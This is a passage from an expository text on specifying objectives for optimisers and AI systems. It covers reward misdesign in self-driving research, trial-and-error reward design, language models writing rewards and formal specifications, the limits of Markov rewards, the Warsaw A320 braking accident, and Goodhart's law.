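Some engineers doubt that this precision is worth having. Guo, Allen and Mistree (2024), in *Optimize or satisfice in engineering design?*, point out that engineering models simplify reality and that the objective itself may be inexact, so the model's optimum is unlikely to be the real system's optimum. They build on goal programming, which sets a target T for each aim, writes f(x) + d⁻ − d⁺ = T, and minimises the shortfall d⁻ and the excess d⁺. They look for designs that come close enough to the targets and are not very sensitive to model errors. With targets of at most 6 for cost and noise, only B meets both. Setting targets takes judgement, as setting weights does, but an engineer may find it easier to say what is good enough than to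 state an exchange rate.

She can also put off the choice by having the software find many Pareto-optimal designs and picking one afterwards. But reinforcement learning usually requires a single reward from the start, so the trade-off has to be part of the reward formula.

### Reading the trade-off in a reward

Most reward functions are weighted sums, so anyone can work out the exchange rates between their aims. Suppose a driving system earns 1 point per kilometre and loses 100 points per collision. A parked car scores 0. A car that crashes every 50 kilometres scores −50 over that distance, while one that crashes every 200 kilometres scores +100. Driving scores higher than staying parked whenever collisions are rarer than one per 100 kilometres, so the function rewards appallingly dangerous driving even though a penalty 100 times the size of the reward may look strict.

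Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, turned this kind of calculation into a test. They compared a car that stays parked, one that reaches its destination, and one that crashes halfway, and calculated the probability of success, p, at which driving and staying parked have equal scores:

G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

On a 10-kilometre trip with the reward above, success scores 10 and a crash scores 5 − 100 = −95, so p is 95/105, or about 0.905. At that rate, the car completes 9.5 trips, or 95 kilometres, for every crash. Adding the 5 kilometres driven before the crash gives 100 kilometres per collision, as before. The reward has another fault on long trips, because a car that crashes halfway through a 300-kilometre trip scores 150 − 100 = 50, which is more than it would have scored by staying parked.

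Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 publications that applied reinforcement learning to driving, and studied ten of them in detail, mostly by corresponding with the people who wrote them. They applied eight checks:

| Check | Finding |
|---|---|
| Does the reward pay for a way of driving, and not only for results? | 13 of 19 clearly did |
| Does it rank trips as people would? | 7 of 9 scored crashing halfway above staying parked |
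| How much risk does it accept? | All 9 accepted more crashes than a drunk 16- or 17-year-old American would have |
| Do trained systems exploit a loophole? | No catastrophic cases, but one racing system kept to the centre of the track at the expense of speed |
| Does it leave out something that matters? | No count; one example is passenger comfort |
| Does it count anything twice? | No count; one example is damage covered by both a collision penalty and a repair penalty |
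| Did the designers tune it by trial and error? | 8 of the 8 who described their process did |
| Does the publication define the whole problem? | 9 of 10 did not |

The results on risk are the most alarming. A car that crashed 2,000 times as often as the drunk teenager would be acceptable under even the strictest of the nine rewards. The teenager's crash rate is a rough estimate, and one of the nine rewards was for a racing video game, which doesn't need real-world safety. But the estimate is very unlikely to explain an error of this size.

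The designers may have chosen such low penalties because a system that has just started learning crashes constantly, and a realistic penalty could teach it never to move. Knox and colleagues reply that a designer can start with a low penalty and raise it to its true value as the driving improves. The final reward would then match the designer's aims, and the lower penalty would serve only as a temporary training aid.

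Many of the rewards mixed these purposes permanently. Because the result of a trip is known only at the end, designers added rewards along the way, such as for staying near the centre of the lane or not changing lanes, a practice known as reward shaping. It can speed up learning, but a penalty for changing lanes also discourages moving away from an erratic driver. In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described a safer method. The designer gives each situation s a score Φ(s) and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, where γ is the factor that discounts later rewards. Over a whole trip the added terms cancel out, except at the start and the end, so the best behaviour stays the same. None of the eight shaped rewards that Knox and colleagues studied in detail came with such a guarantee.

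Even a term that measures results can poorly reflect what people want. Knox and colleagues compare a car that always stops halfway to the destination with one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before leaving. Both make the same average progress, but most commuters would prefer the cancellations. Knox and colleagues also suggest expressing every aim in money. The US Department of Transportation, for example, valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020 for decisions about small risks of death. Somebody still has to judge what each outcome is worth, but people can dispute a price more easily than a weight that a programmer found by trial and error.

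### How practitioners write rewards

*The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) examined how people design rewards for a problem with a known right answer. In a survey of 24 practitioners, 92% said they had used trial and error to design their latest reward. A different group of 30 people then had an hour each to train an agent in a small simulated grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent is hungry on every step unless it has just eaten, and it cannot eat while thirsty. On each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. The aim is for the agent to be hungry on as few of the 200 steps as possible.

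Participants had to choose only four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. A reward of 1 for each step without hunger and 0 otherwise would have been correct, and the available algorithms could learn from it. But 97% of participants added other rewards or penalties, and 53% submitted a reward that failed to encode the task in at least some layouts. Most failures appeared only in harder layouts. When the food and water were in adjacent corners, 83% of the submitted rewards were valid, but only 47% were valid when they were in opposite corners.

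One participant gave the best state, being neither hungry nor thirsty, a reward of 1, and the worst, being both, −1. Being hungry but not thirsty got 0.3, and being thirsty but not hungry got −0.35. This looks reasonable as a ranking, but the agent maximises its total reward over time. It can collect 0.3 repeatedly by staying at the water and drinking. If it sets off for the food, it may become thirsty on the way and lose a point on each step back to the water. The best policy under this reward is therefore to drink forever and never eat. About 83% of participants chose numbers by ranking situations in this way, while only 30% mentioned how rewards add up.

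Trial and error also fitted rewards too closely to one training method. Of the 22 participants who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easy layouts, 15 had earlier tried a reward that did much better than their final one with at least one of three standard algorithms. In one case, the same algorithm scored about 138,000 with the earlier reward and about 1,000 with the final one. This test was fairly easy to fail, because one better result with any of the three algorithms was enough. In a larger experiment that gives stronger evidence, Booth and colleagues ranked 5,196 rewards by how well agents learned from them, then ranked them again after reducing the weight given to later rewards from 0.99 per step to 0.8. The two rankings were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.07 on a scale from −1 to 1.

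The participants were mostly students, the sessions were short, and there was only one task, so the exact percentages may not apply to experienced teams. The task was also unusually easy to specify, since everyone knew the true measure of success. The errors would be harder to notice in tasks such as driving, where nobody has such a measure.

### Language models as reward designers

Both studies predate most of the work in which language models write reward functions. In 2023 Yecheng Jason Ma and colleagues introduced Eureka, in which GPT-4 reads the code of a simulated environment and writes several rewards. The software trains a system with each one, and GPT-4 uses the results to write better rewards. Eureka's rewards outperformed those of human experts on 83% of 29 simulated tasks, most of them in robotics.

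Eureka largely automates trial and error, and does it much faster than a person could. But each of its tasks came with a measure of success for comparing the trained systems. A language model can therefore be very good at finding a reward that leads to success without defining success itself. If the measure counted only distance travelled, Eureka could find a reward that trains a car to drive fast and dangerously.

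Later methods differ in how they search for rewards and where they get feedback. REvolve evolves rewards with the help of human feedback, and RF-Agent uses a language model to explore possible rewards by tree search. Human feedback allows for judgement where no measure of success exists, and systems can also learn a reward directly from people's choices. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) and *ROOT* (2026), which tries to discover rewards for behaviour that users specify, both cite REvolve and RF-Agent, and both still cite the study by Booth and colleagues.

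*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) introduces a measure that designers can use to check how closely a reward's ranking of behaviours agrees with a person's. A designer who ranked an early crash below a parked car would have found the fault in most of the driving rewards. But the paper warns that the measure may mislead if people's stated preferences do not reflect what they really believe. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) extends the approach from tuning rewards to learning them.

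### Preferences that form during the interview

Psychologists have found that people often have no settled trade-off to report. Paul Slovic and others argued that people construct many preferences while answering, and that the form of the question affects the result. In a 1988 study by Amos Tversky, Shmuel Sattath and Slovic, people considered two road safety programmes, one that would hold casualties to 500 a year at a cost of $55 million and another that would hold them to 570 at a cost of $12 million. About two-thirds of those asked to choose took the safer programme. Others saw the same figures with one cost missing, and filled in the amount that would make the programmes equally good. Nearly all of their answers implied that the cheaper programme was better.

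The safer programme costs $43 million more and prevents 70 more casualties, or about $614,000 per casualty prevented. An analyst who asked people to choose between the programmes would conclude that preventing a casualty was worth more than that, while one who asked them to fill in a missing cost that made the programmes equally attractive would conclude that it was worth less. Either analyst could put the resulting figure into an objective and say that it represented the public's preferences.

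This is a serious problem for Keeney and Raiffa's method, which depends on answers to unfamiliar questions. Their remedy is to ask for the same trade-off in several ways and have the person resolve any contradictions. In 1999 John Payne, James Bettman and David Schkade accepted that people construct preferences, and proposed a "building code", a set of rules for doing it well. An engineer who has thought about both versions of a question has better grounds for her weights than if she had answered only one.

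Abandoning the formula doesn't solve the problem, because an engineer who picks a fan by instinct may also be swayed by whether she first saw the price or heard the motor. Constructed preferences are not completely arbitrary, since almost nobody would knowingly choose a fan that is both noisier and more expensive. The evidence suggests that an objective should come with a range of plausible weights. If the same design scores best throughout the range, the exact weight doesn't matter.

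### Options on a par

In *The Possibility of Parity* (2002), the philosopher Ruth Chang argues that two options can be comparable even when neither is better and they are not equally good. She calls such options "on a par". The difficulty this raises would remain even if people's preferences were stable.

Suppose the engineer has carefully compared the cheap, noisy fan A with the quiet, expensive fan C and thinks neither is better. The supplier then lowers the price of A slightly, which makes A a better offer than it was. If A and C had been exactly equal, A would now be better than C. But she may still think neither is better, in which case they were not exactly equal before the discount.

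No single objective can reproduce this pattern. Any f scores A above C, below C or equal to it, and if the scores are equal, any improvement to A breaks the tie. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) similarly distinguishes being indifferent between two options from having no preference at all. A single objective therefore ranks A and C or treats them as equal, when the engineer did neither.

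Some philosophers doubt that parity exists. Someone who hesitates between two fans may simply not know which is better, in which case more careful thought could settle it. John Broome argues that "better" is vague, as "bald" is, and that many hard comparisons fall within its vague region. These explanations are hard to tell apart because each predicts the same hesitation.

A designer can avoid much of the dispute by using several objectives, each with different reasonable weights, and ranking one design above another only if all of them agree. A small discount then need not settle the choice between A and C, but a fan that is both cheaper and quieter than another still ranks above it. This specification is formal but incomplete, because it leaves some choices to her. She could also use one objective and accept that some of its rankings are arbitrary. That does little harm with a fan, since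 she has to buy one anyway. It is riskier if an optimiser makes thousands of such choices and people later treat its ranking as a fact about what was best.

### Arrow's theorem

Some engineers have argued that any method of combining criteria faces a mathematical obstacle. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow studied rules that combine voters' rankings of three or more options into one collective ranking. He proved that no such rule can work for every possible set of rankings and also meet three conditions. First, if every voter ranks X above Y, the collective ranking must do so too. Second, the collective ranking of X and Y must depend only on how voters rank those two. Third, no single voter may always get their way.

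The theorem seems to apply to design if criteria take the place of voters. Suppose that the engineer has three brackets, and ranks them as follows:

- By mass: P, Q, R
- By stiffness: Q, R, P
- By cost: R, P, Q

Suppose three options, P, Q and R, are compared on three criteria. P beats Q on two of the criteria, Q beats R on two, and R beats P on two, so a majority vote among the criteria has no winner. A strict priority order avoids this cycle, but only by making the top criterion what Arrow called a dictator, meaning that it determines the ranking of any two options that differ on it.

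George Hazelrigg brought Arrow's theorem into engineering design in 1996, mainly to argue that a group of customers may have no coherent collective preference for a design team to maximise. Michael Scott and Erik Antonsson objected in 1999 that choosing between engineering criteria is a different problem from holding an election. They argued that the rules Arrow studied use only rankings, whereas an engineer knows how much lighter or stiffer one bracket is than another and can judge how much those differences matter. Maarten Franssen replied in 2005 that measuring a property doesn't measure its value. A scale shows that one bracket is 30 grams lighter, but not how good that is or how it compares with a gain in stiffness.

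The three fans show that each side is partly right. From the rankings alone, we know only that B comes second on both aims. Every rule that picks B needs actual scores. The noise limit of 6 only compares each fan's noise with a threshold, whereas the worst-score and squared-score rules treat one point of cost as comparable with one point of noise. If the engineer can make that comparison, Arrow's theorem does not stop her from combining the scores. The theorem therefore does not rule out a formula for competing criteria, but it does show that rankings are not enough to build one.

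Combining competing aims into one objective is harder when the objective has to represent many people. Knox and colleagues point out that the reward for a self-driving car affects passengers, pedestrians, manufacturers and regulators. These groups may not agree on how to weigh a gain for one against a loss for another, and a human committee would face the same problem.

### Tasks that no reward can express

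Reinforcement learning usually uses a Markov reward, which depends only on the current situation, the action and sometimes the next situation, not on what happened earlier. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved that there are some tasks no Markov reward can express.

One of their examples requires a system to take different actions in two situations. Imagine a security robot that visits the front door of a building and then the back door. It can lock each door or leave it open. The owner wants exactly one door locked, so that people can get out but a guard has only one entrance to watch. The robot's situation consists only of which door it is at. Let the reward be a for locking the front door and b for leaving it open, and c for locking the back door and d for leaving it open. The totals are:

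| Behaviour | Total reward | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|
| Lock only the front | a + d | Yes |
| Lock only the back | b + c | Yes |
| Lock both | a + c | No |
| Lock neither | b + d | No |

The two acceptable totals add up to a + b + c + d, and so do the two unacceptable ones. No choice of numbers can therefore make both acceptable behaviours score more than both unacceptable ones, because the first sum would then have to be larger than the second. Discounting later rewards doesn't help, because it multiplies c and d by the same factor.

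A similar task is to cross a grid by always moving in the same direction, where any direction will do. Inexpressible tasks also occur outside contrived examples. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable behaviours in small simulated environments, and under nearly every setting they tried, some sets could not be expressed as a reward. They also found efficient algorithms that construct a suitable reward or establish that none exists, but the designer has to know the environment to use them. A task may be expressible in each of several environments even though no single reward works in all of them.

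The owner can still state the requirement briefly and precisely as "exactly one door is locked", and a machine can check it. If the robot's situation at the back door includes a record of whether it locked the front door, a reward of 1 for doing the opposite solves the problem. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows that two other formal languages can express an ordering of this kind: reward machines, which keep track of earlier events, and linear temporal logic, which describes what must happen over time.

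Another solution is to keep several rewards separate. The owner could count locked doors with one reward and open doors with another, and require at least one of each. A deterministic policy always takes the same action in the same situation. Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, proves that every collection of acceptable deterministic policies, apart from degenerate cases, has a set of Markov rewards that characterises it.

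Bowling and colleagues identify the exact conditions under which a Markov reward can express a goal. Preferences between probability distributions over histories, where a history is everything the system observes and does, must satisfy five conditions. They must be complete and free of cycles. They must be continuous, so that whenever one outcome lies between two others, some gamble on the outer two is exactly as good as the middle one. They must also be independent, which means that mixing two options with the same third option never reverses their order. The fifth condition, which concerns time, is that adding the same first step to two histories scales the difference in value between them by a fixed factor for that step. The robot's task violates this condition because locking the front door reverses which action is better at the back.

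Hard limits can violate independence and continuity. Suppose the factory manager wants the lowest average cost with an average noise of at most 6. Buying only C meets the limit and buying only A doesn't, so C is better. Now suppose half of every purchase must be C. The manager can then buy all C, at an average cost of 9, or half A and half C, with an average cost and noise of 5. Both meet the limit, so the cheaper mix is now better. The same reversal occurs if the shares are probabilities, as in the independence condition. No fixed score for each fan, averaged over the purchase, can produce both rankings.

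Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, find that a single Markov reward cannot express most multi-objective tasks, risk-sensitive tasks, or what they call modal tasks. They also outline algorithms for some of these tasks. A designer who meets such a limit can therefore often choose a richer formal language. The manager's requirement concerns the noise of the whole hall, and she can state it exactly if she stops trying to score each fan separately.

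## Checking that a specification says what was meant

Verification takes a formal specification as given, so its writer still has to check whether it says what she meant. Lahiri (2026) points out in *Intent Formalization* that only the user can determine whether a specification is correct, since her intent exists only in her head. Tests and reviewers can expose mistakes, but a test is also someone's attempt to record that intent, and a reviewer can misunderstand it.

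Most measurements of errors in specifications come from software, where a computer can test a specification on many small cases. *It's the Specification, Stupid!*, an opinion article in *Communications of the ACM*, claims that errors are at least as common in specifications as in the programs written to meet them. It gives no figures, but several recent studies have counted specification errors directly.

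### A specification that an empty list satisfies

One of Lahiri's examples is a function that should return the common elements of two lists, a and b. GPT-4 wrote a specification with two conditions:

- For every x, if x is in the result, then x is in a and x is in b.
- No value appears in the result twice.

Expert reviewers labelled this specification "strong". But a function that always returns an empty list satisfies it, because an empty list contains nothing that could break either condition. The specification is therefore too weak. The repair is to make the first condition work in both directions:

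x is in the result ⇔ x is in a and x is in b

The sign ⇔ means "if and only if", so the result must now contain every common element as well as nothing else. If a is [1, 2, 3] and b is [2, 3, 4], the two versions treat some possible results as follows:

| Result | One-way version | Two-way version |
|---|---|---|
| [2, 3] | Accepts | Accepts |
| [3, 2] | Accepts | Accepts |
| [2] | Accepts | Rejects |
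| [ ] | Accepts | Rejects |
| [1, 2, 3] | Rejects | Rejects |
| [2, 2, 3] | Rejects | Rejects |

Lahiri describes a way to find such faults automatically, before anyone has written the function. It uses tests that pair an input with a correct output. A specification that rejects one of these outputs is too strong. The software then changes the correct outputs into wrong ones and measures what share of the wrong outputs the specification rejects. Of the last four results in the table, all of which are wrong, the one-way version rejects two and the two-way version rejects all four. When Lahiri applied this method to a larger set of specifications, it exposed three that reviewers had mislabelled and two that were inconsistent because of copying errors.

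The score's reliability depends on the wrong outputs used to compute it. Lahiri says they should resemble the mistakes that people and AI systems actually make, which is hard to achieve. Someone also has to decide which outputs are wrong. Both versions accept [3, 2], which is a fault only if the user cares about the order.

A specification can be useful even if it misses many bugs. Language models wrote conditions for the programs in Defects4J, a collection of hundreds of real bugs in Java software, and these conditions caught one bug in eight. An older tool that infers conditions from program runs had missed some of those bugs.

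Researchers usually call specifications "sound" or "complete", but they disagree about what the words mean. Lahiri calls a specification sound if it isn't too strong, and complete if it isn't too weak. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) uses the two words the other way round. The terms "too weak" and "too strong" avoid this confusion.

### Asking the user about particular cases

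A user who can't read a logical formula can often judge an example. Lahiri and colleagues at Microsoft used this in TiCoder, which uses a language model to generate several candidate programs for the same request, along with tests on which the candidates behave differently. TiCoder shows the user one test at a time, and she marks it as right or wrong, or says that the case is undefined. TiCoder then discards the candidates that are inconsistent with her answer.

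Suppose she asks for the elements that two lists share. TiCoder might first show her the lists [1, 2, 3] and [2, 3, 4] with the result [2, 3], which she accepts. It then shows her [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] with the result [2, 2]. She rejects this, so TiCoder drops every program that keeps repeated values. She never had to state a rule about repeats, and like Boehm's customers, she may not have known what she wanted until she saw the example.

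A few good questions can narrow several candidates to one. If there are eight and each answer rules out half of those remaining, three answers are enough.

Lahiri and colleagues tested TiCoder with 15 professional developers, who judged whether AI-written code was correct. The developers were right 40% of the time without TiCoder and 84% of the time with it, and they found the work less mentally demanding with it. The study was small, used benchmark problems, and was run by TiCoder's creators, so the size of the gain is uncertain, though a gain this large is unlikely to be only chance.

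The method's main weakness is that it produces questions only about points on which the candidates differ. If every candidate bracket has a rib across its bolt heads, no question will be about the bolts. Generating more varied candidates would help, but Lahiri notes that this takes a lot of resources for large programs, and lists choosing what to ask as an open problem.

### How well language models write specifications

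Agarwal and colleagues measured how often AI systems can turn a written problem into a correct formal specification. They took 581 problems from Codeforces, a website for programming contests, and had each system write specifications for Verus, a tool that verifies programs in the language Rust. Each specification has a precondition P, which states which inputs are valid, and a postcondition Q, which states which outputs are correct for a given input. Together they form a contract:

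for every input x, if P(x) is true, then Q(x, program(x)) is true

Agarwal and colleagues illustrate their four kinds of test with a simpler problem than those in the benchmark. A program receives a sorted list and a number, and must return the number's first position in the list, counting from zero, or −1 if the number is absent.

| What the specification should do | Example | A mistake that this test catches | Effect on the contract |
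|---|---|---|---|
| Accept valid inputs | The list [10, 20, 20, 20, 30] | P requires each number to be larger than the one before | Too weak |
| Reject invalid inputs | The unsorted list [3, 2, 3] | P checks only the length of the list | Too strong |
| Accept correct outputs | −1 when searching the first list for 24 | Q requires a position in the list | Too strong |
| Reject incorrect outputs | 3 when searching the first list for 20 | Q allows any position that holds 20 | Too weak |

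Making a precondition stricter makes a program easier to verify, which may seem counterintuitive. If P excludes a valid list, the contract requires nothing for that list, and the verifier will approve a program that crashes on it. If P admits an unsorted list, the contract requires a correct answer for that list too, so a program that reasonably relies on the list being sorted will fail verification.

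The contests supplied many of the test cases. After a contestant's program has passed the official tests, rivals can try to "hack" it with an input designed to break it. An input that Codeforces rejects as invalid becomes a test of the precondition. For a valid input, Codeforces also checks the program's output, which gives an example of a correct or incorrect output. The average problem has 80 valid and 21 invalid inputs, and 78 correct and 55 incorrect outputs. Verus normally analyses specifications without running them, so Agarwal and colleagues extended a feature that converts them into code and ran that code whenever the analysis gave no answer.

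Each system had 75 minutes and $2.50 per problem. It could use Verus and three sample tests, all of them examples that a correct specification should accept. A specification passed only if it correctly accepted or rejected every test case, including the hidden ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote passing specifications for 77.8% of the problems, GPT-5.3-Codex for 57.8% and Claude Opus 4.6 for 51.1%. Three models with publicly available weights scored between 21.5% and 25.5%. Many of their specifications did not compile, so their scores partly reflect unfamiliarity with Verus. All of these models date from early 2026 or before, and newer ones may well do better.

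The models would have scored higher on tests that only checked whether good inputs and outputs were accepted. GPT-5.3-Codex passed those tests on 76.6% of the problems, nearly 19 percentage points more than when it also had to reject bad inputs and outputs. For Gemini the difference was about 5 points. An engineer who tests her specification only on designs she likes will similarly miss most of the ways it is too weak.

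Agarwal and colleagues found three recurring errors in the specifications that models wrote. Some omitted a guarantee about the input that was given in the problem, such as that a solution exists. Some allowed incorrect outputs, for example pairs of numbers with a common factor where the problem asked for pairs without one. Some excluded correct outputs. In one case, Gemini's description of the allowed answers was so complicated that it left some out, while Opus succeeded with a simpler description.

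The difficulty of the problems doesn't fully explain these errors. Agarwal and colleagues looked at 187 problems for which GPT-5.3-Codex had written a wrong specification and every input had exactly one correct output. The same model wrote a correct Python program for 153 of them, or 82%. Some of this gap is probably because the model had seen much more Python than Verus in training. But writing a correct program is also a different task from describing everything a correct program could do.

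Language models are also unreliable checkers. GPT-5.3-Codex reviewed 191 of its own specifications that compiled but failed at least one test, and approved 49 of them (26%). A model that misread a problem when writing the specification may misread it again when checking, so a different model might miss fewer errors.

Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that contest problems are simpler than real software. Contest problems are also unusually precise. A typical one specifies the permitted range of every input and what to print if there is no answer, and the contest website can already check any output. Most design briefs have none of this. The benchmark therefore measures how well a system translates exact English into logic, and the system would probably do worse with a brief such as "design a light bracket for this instrument".

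### A perfect score for a useless contract

Nair, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Type-checking*, show how badly an incomplete set of tests can mislead. They wrote by hand several specifications of a very simple requirement, to return any integer y larger than a given integer x. For each of the inputs −1, 0 and 1, they tested two correct outputs, x + 1 and x + 2, and two incorrect ones, x and x − 1. They also checked whether each specification's precondition accepted the three inputs.

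| Precondition | Postcondition | Correct outputs accepted | Incorrect outputs rejected | Required inputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always true | y > x | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 3 |
| Always true | y ≥ x | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 3 of 3 |
| Always true | y = x + 1 | 3 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 3 |
| x > 0 | y > x | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 1 of 3 |
| Never true | y > x | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 0 of 3 |

The contract in the last row is useless despite its perfect scores on outputs, because its "if" part is never true. Every program satisfies it, including one that always returns zero, and a verifier would correctly report that such a program meets its specification. An engineer could make a similar mistake by requiring a bracket to hold only under loads it will never carry.

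Nair and colleagues wrote this example to test their measurements and did not measure how often language models make the mistake. The mistake is also easy to catch once someone thinks to look for it, since the tests of valid inputs that Agarwal and colleagues used would expose it.

### When the tests are wrong

Testing a specification relies on the tests being right. Nair and colleagues examined a task from the CLEVER collection that asks for a program to calculate the area of a triangle. The reference specification, or model answer, should have required twice the area divided by the base to equal the height whenever the base isn't zero. A misplaced condition made this rule apply only if the base was both zero and not zero, which is impossible, so the reference accepts an area of 999 for a base of 2 and a height of 3. A correct specification would require an area of 3 and therefore wouldn't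 match the reference.

Testing software can fail as well. In the same study, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote specifications for tasks from another collection, VERINA, and the evaluation recorded 469 failures. Of these, 357 coincided with errors in the testing software, and Nair and colleagues could not confirm a real mistake in the other 112. Someone who read only the scores would have blamed the model for all 469.

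Wrong tests have also affected SWE-bench, a widely used measure of how well AI systems repair real software. A system receives a problem report and changes the code, and tests check whether the change works. The project's developers wrote those tests for their own repair, so a test may require a detail missing from the report, such as the exact wording of an error message. In 2024 OpenAI had 93 software developers screen 1,699 of the tasks, and they flagged 61% because the tests might reject valid solutions. OpenAI then released SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that had passed the screening.

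Despite this screening, a 2026 OpenAI audit of SWE-bench Verified and a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, found tests that rejected correct solutions or were otherwise broken. Tests can also be too weak, since a project's maintainers sometimes turn down code that passes all of them. A failed test is therefore evidence that either the code or the test is wrong, and somebody has to read both to find out which.

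### Assumptions about the world

A machine can meet a well-tested specification and still fail at its purpose, because the specification relies on assumptions about the world. The computer scientists Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson developed a framework for this in the 1990s. Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, defines a requirement as a condition on the environment, meaning the part of the world outside the machine. A specification tells programmers enough to build the machine without knowing anything more about the environment. Zave and Jackson's rule, which Godfrey, Berry and Trefler (2023), in *A reference model for requirements engineering*, teach as the Zave–Jackson Validation Formula, connects the two:

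K, S ⊢ R

Here R is the requirement, S is the specification, and K is what the designers know or assume about the environment. The sign ⊢ means that K and S together are enough to prove R. For the bracket, R is that a technician can fasten the bolts, S is that a certain cylinder contains no metal, and K is that the technician's wrench fits inside the cylinder. If the workshop buys a wrench too bulky for the cylinder, a bracket that meets S will no longer meet R.

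An accident in Warsaw on 14 September 1993 shows what can happen when K is false. A Lufthansa Airbus A320 ran off the end of a wet runway, killing one of the pilots and a passenger. The Polish accident report (transcribed by the University of Bielefeld, 1996) gives the conditions under which the crew could brake. Reverse thrust, which directs engine power forwards, was available only if the shock absorbers on both main landing legs were compressed, which took a load of at least 6,300 kilograms on each. The ground spoilers, wing panels that reduce lift and so press the aircraft onto its wheels, needed either the same compression or a wheel speed above 72 knots on both sides.

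There was a good reason for restricting the reversers. In 1991 one deployed in flight on a Lauda Air Boeing 767, and all 223 people on board died. The requirement was, roughly, that reverse thrust should be available on the ground and never in the air. The specification achieved this only if two assumptions about landings were true:

- If both legs are compressed, the aircraft is on the ground.
- If the aircraft is on the ground, both legs are compressed.

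The second assumption failed in Warsaw. The crew had heard warnings of windshear (a sudden change in the wind) and approached about 20 knots faster than normal, as the airline's manual allowed. They also banked to the right against a crosswind. The right wheels touched down 770 metres along the 2,800-metre runway, but the left leg did not register contact until nine seconds later, at 1,525 metres. The crew had already set the reversers to full but could not override the system, and the aircraft travelled roughly 400 metres before the system released them. The wheel brakes, which had their own conditions, took about four seconds more. The aircraft left the runway at 72 knots and hit an embankment 90 metres further on.

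The specification was too strong, because it ruled out braking that everyone on board would have wanted. A weaker one that required only one compressed landing gear leg would have let the reversers work sooner in Warsaw, but it would also have given less protection against their deploying as an aircraft bounced back into the air.

The braking logic was one of several causes. The aircraft had a tailwind of about 18 knots when it touched down, three of its tyres were badly worn, and the crew tried to brake instead of taking off again for another attempt. The Polish commission mainly blamed the crew's decisions and treated the aircraft's design as a contributing factor. The accident is still a clear example of Zave and Jackson's rule, because the braking systems worked as specified. More testing of the software against its specification would not have revealed the problem, because finding it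 required asking how an aircraft behaves when it lands fast, on one leg, in a crosswind.

### Verifying a whole system at once

A computer system contains many specifications besides the one its user cares about. A program relies on the definition of its programming language, the compiler relies on the definition of the machine's instructions, and so on down to the circuits. Each definition may be wrong, and some are as long as a book. *It's the Specification, Stupid!* notes that formally verified software often still contains alarming bugs, and attributes them to gaps between specifications and the real systems they describe.

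*Simplifying Alignment by Expanding Scope*, an essay by an engineer who builds verified systems, replies that people can reduce the number of specifications they have to trust by verifying more of the system. Suppose that A describes what the application should do, L defines the programming language, M defines the machine's instructions, and H defines the language in which engineers describe the circuits. Engineers then prove three things:

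- Given H, the processor follows M.
- Given M, the compiler's output follows L.
- Given L, the program satisfies A.

Together, these prove that the whole system satisfies A, given H. L and M are only steps in the proof, so an auditor doesn't have to read them. If L is too strong for the compiler to satisfy, the proof about the compiler fails, and if L is too weak, the proof about the program fails.

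The essay's example is a program that tries to read the 101st item in a list of 100. C leaves the result undefined, so the compiler may do anything. Suppose the programmer assumes that the program will get a harmless default value, while the compiler's designers assume that no program ever does this. The compiler may then remove safety checks from the code that follows. Separate proofs about the program and the compiler could each succeed with their own version of L, but a single proof needs one version for both, which exposes the disagreement.

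Small systems of this kind already exist. One controls a light bulb over the internet, with a proof that covers everything from the program to the processor. Another opens a model garage door only for the holder of a secret digital key, though its proof covers just the software. These are much simpler than a browser or an aircraft, but they show that the method works in practice. Where it is too expensive, shared specifications could still save effort. *It's the Specification, Stupid!* estimates that 100 to 120 person-years of coordinated work could produce eight to ten reusable specifications for common parts of software systems.

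End-to-end verification is a good answer to worries about L and M, but people still need to check A and H. The essay accepts that top-level specifications remain hard to get right, and that existing proofs assume perfect knowledge of the layer underneath, which a system acting in the physical world will not have. Verification can also miss errors in L or M that affect something A doesn't cover, such as the system's power use.

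The garage door has the same kind of weakness as the aircraft in Warsaw. Its owner wants to keep other people out, but the proof covers this only assuming nobody else has the key. If a thief steals the device that holds the key, the door will open for him exactly as specified. Extending the proof down to the circuits would not prevent this, but if the specification also had to cover the owner and the thief, somebody would at least have to write the assumption down, where another person could question it.

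## What optimisation does to an incomplete objective

Even a carefully checked specification usually leaves something out, and how much that matters depends on how hard an optimiser searches. An engineer who sketches three brackets and picks the lightest will probably get a usable one, because she drew all three with reachable bolts out of habit. A solver with the same objective that compares a million shapes will find many with unreachable bolts, and the lightest may well be one of them.

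Economists know a version of this as Goodhart's law, often stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". An engineer can't tell from the saying when this will happen or how much she could lose, but a small example gives some idea.

### A budget of 100

Suppose a factory manager splits a budget of 100, spending a on making a machine faster and b on maintaining it. The true value of the result is √a + √b, so each extra unit spent on either adds less than the one before. Her written objective includes only a. The last column of the table shows the results when natural logarithms replace the square roots.

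| a | b | √a + √b | ln a + ln b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 12.6 | 6.8 |
| 50 | 50 | 14.1 | 7.8 |
| 90 | 10 | 12.6 | 6.8 |
| 99 | 1 | 10.9 | 4.6 |
| 99.99 | 0.01 | 10.1 | 0.0 |
| 100 | 0 | 10.0 | Falls without limit |

If she starts by spending 10 on speed, following the incomplete objective helps her at first, because raising a improves the true value until the split is even. The true value then falls, but it stays at or above its starting level until a passes 90. Beyond that it falls quickly. Moving the last unit from maintenance to speed gains 0.05 and loses 1.

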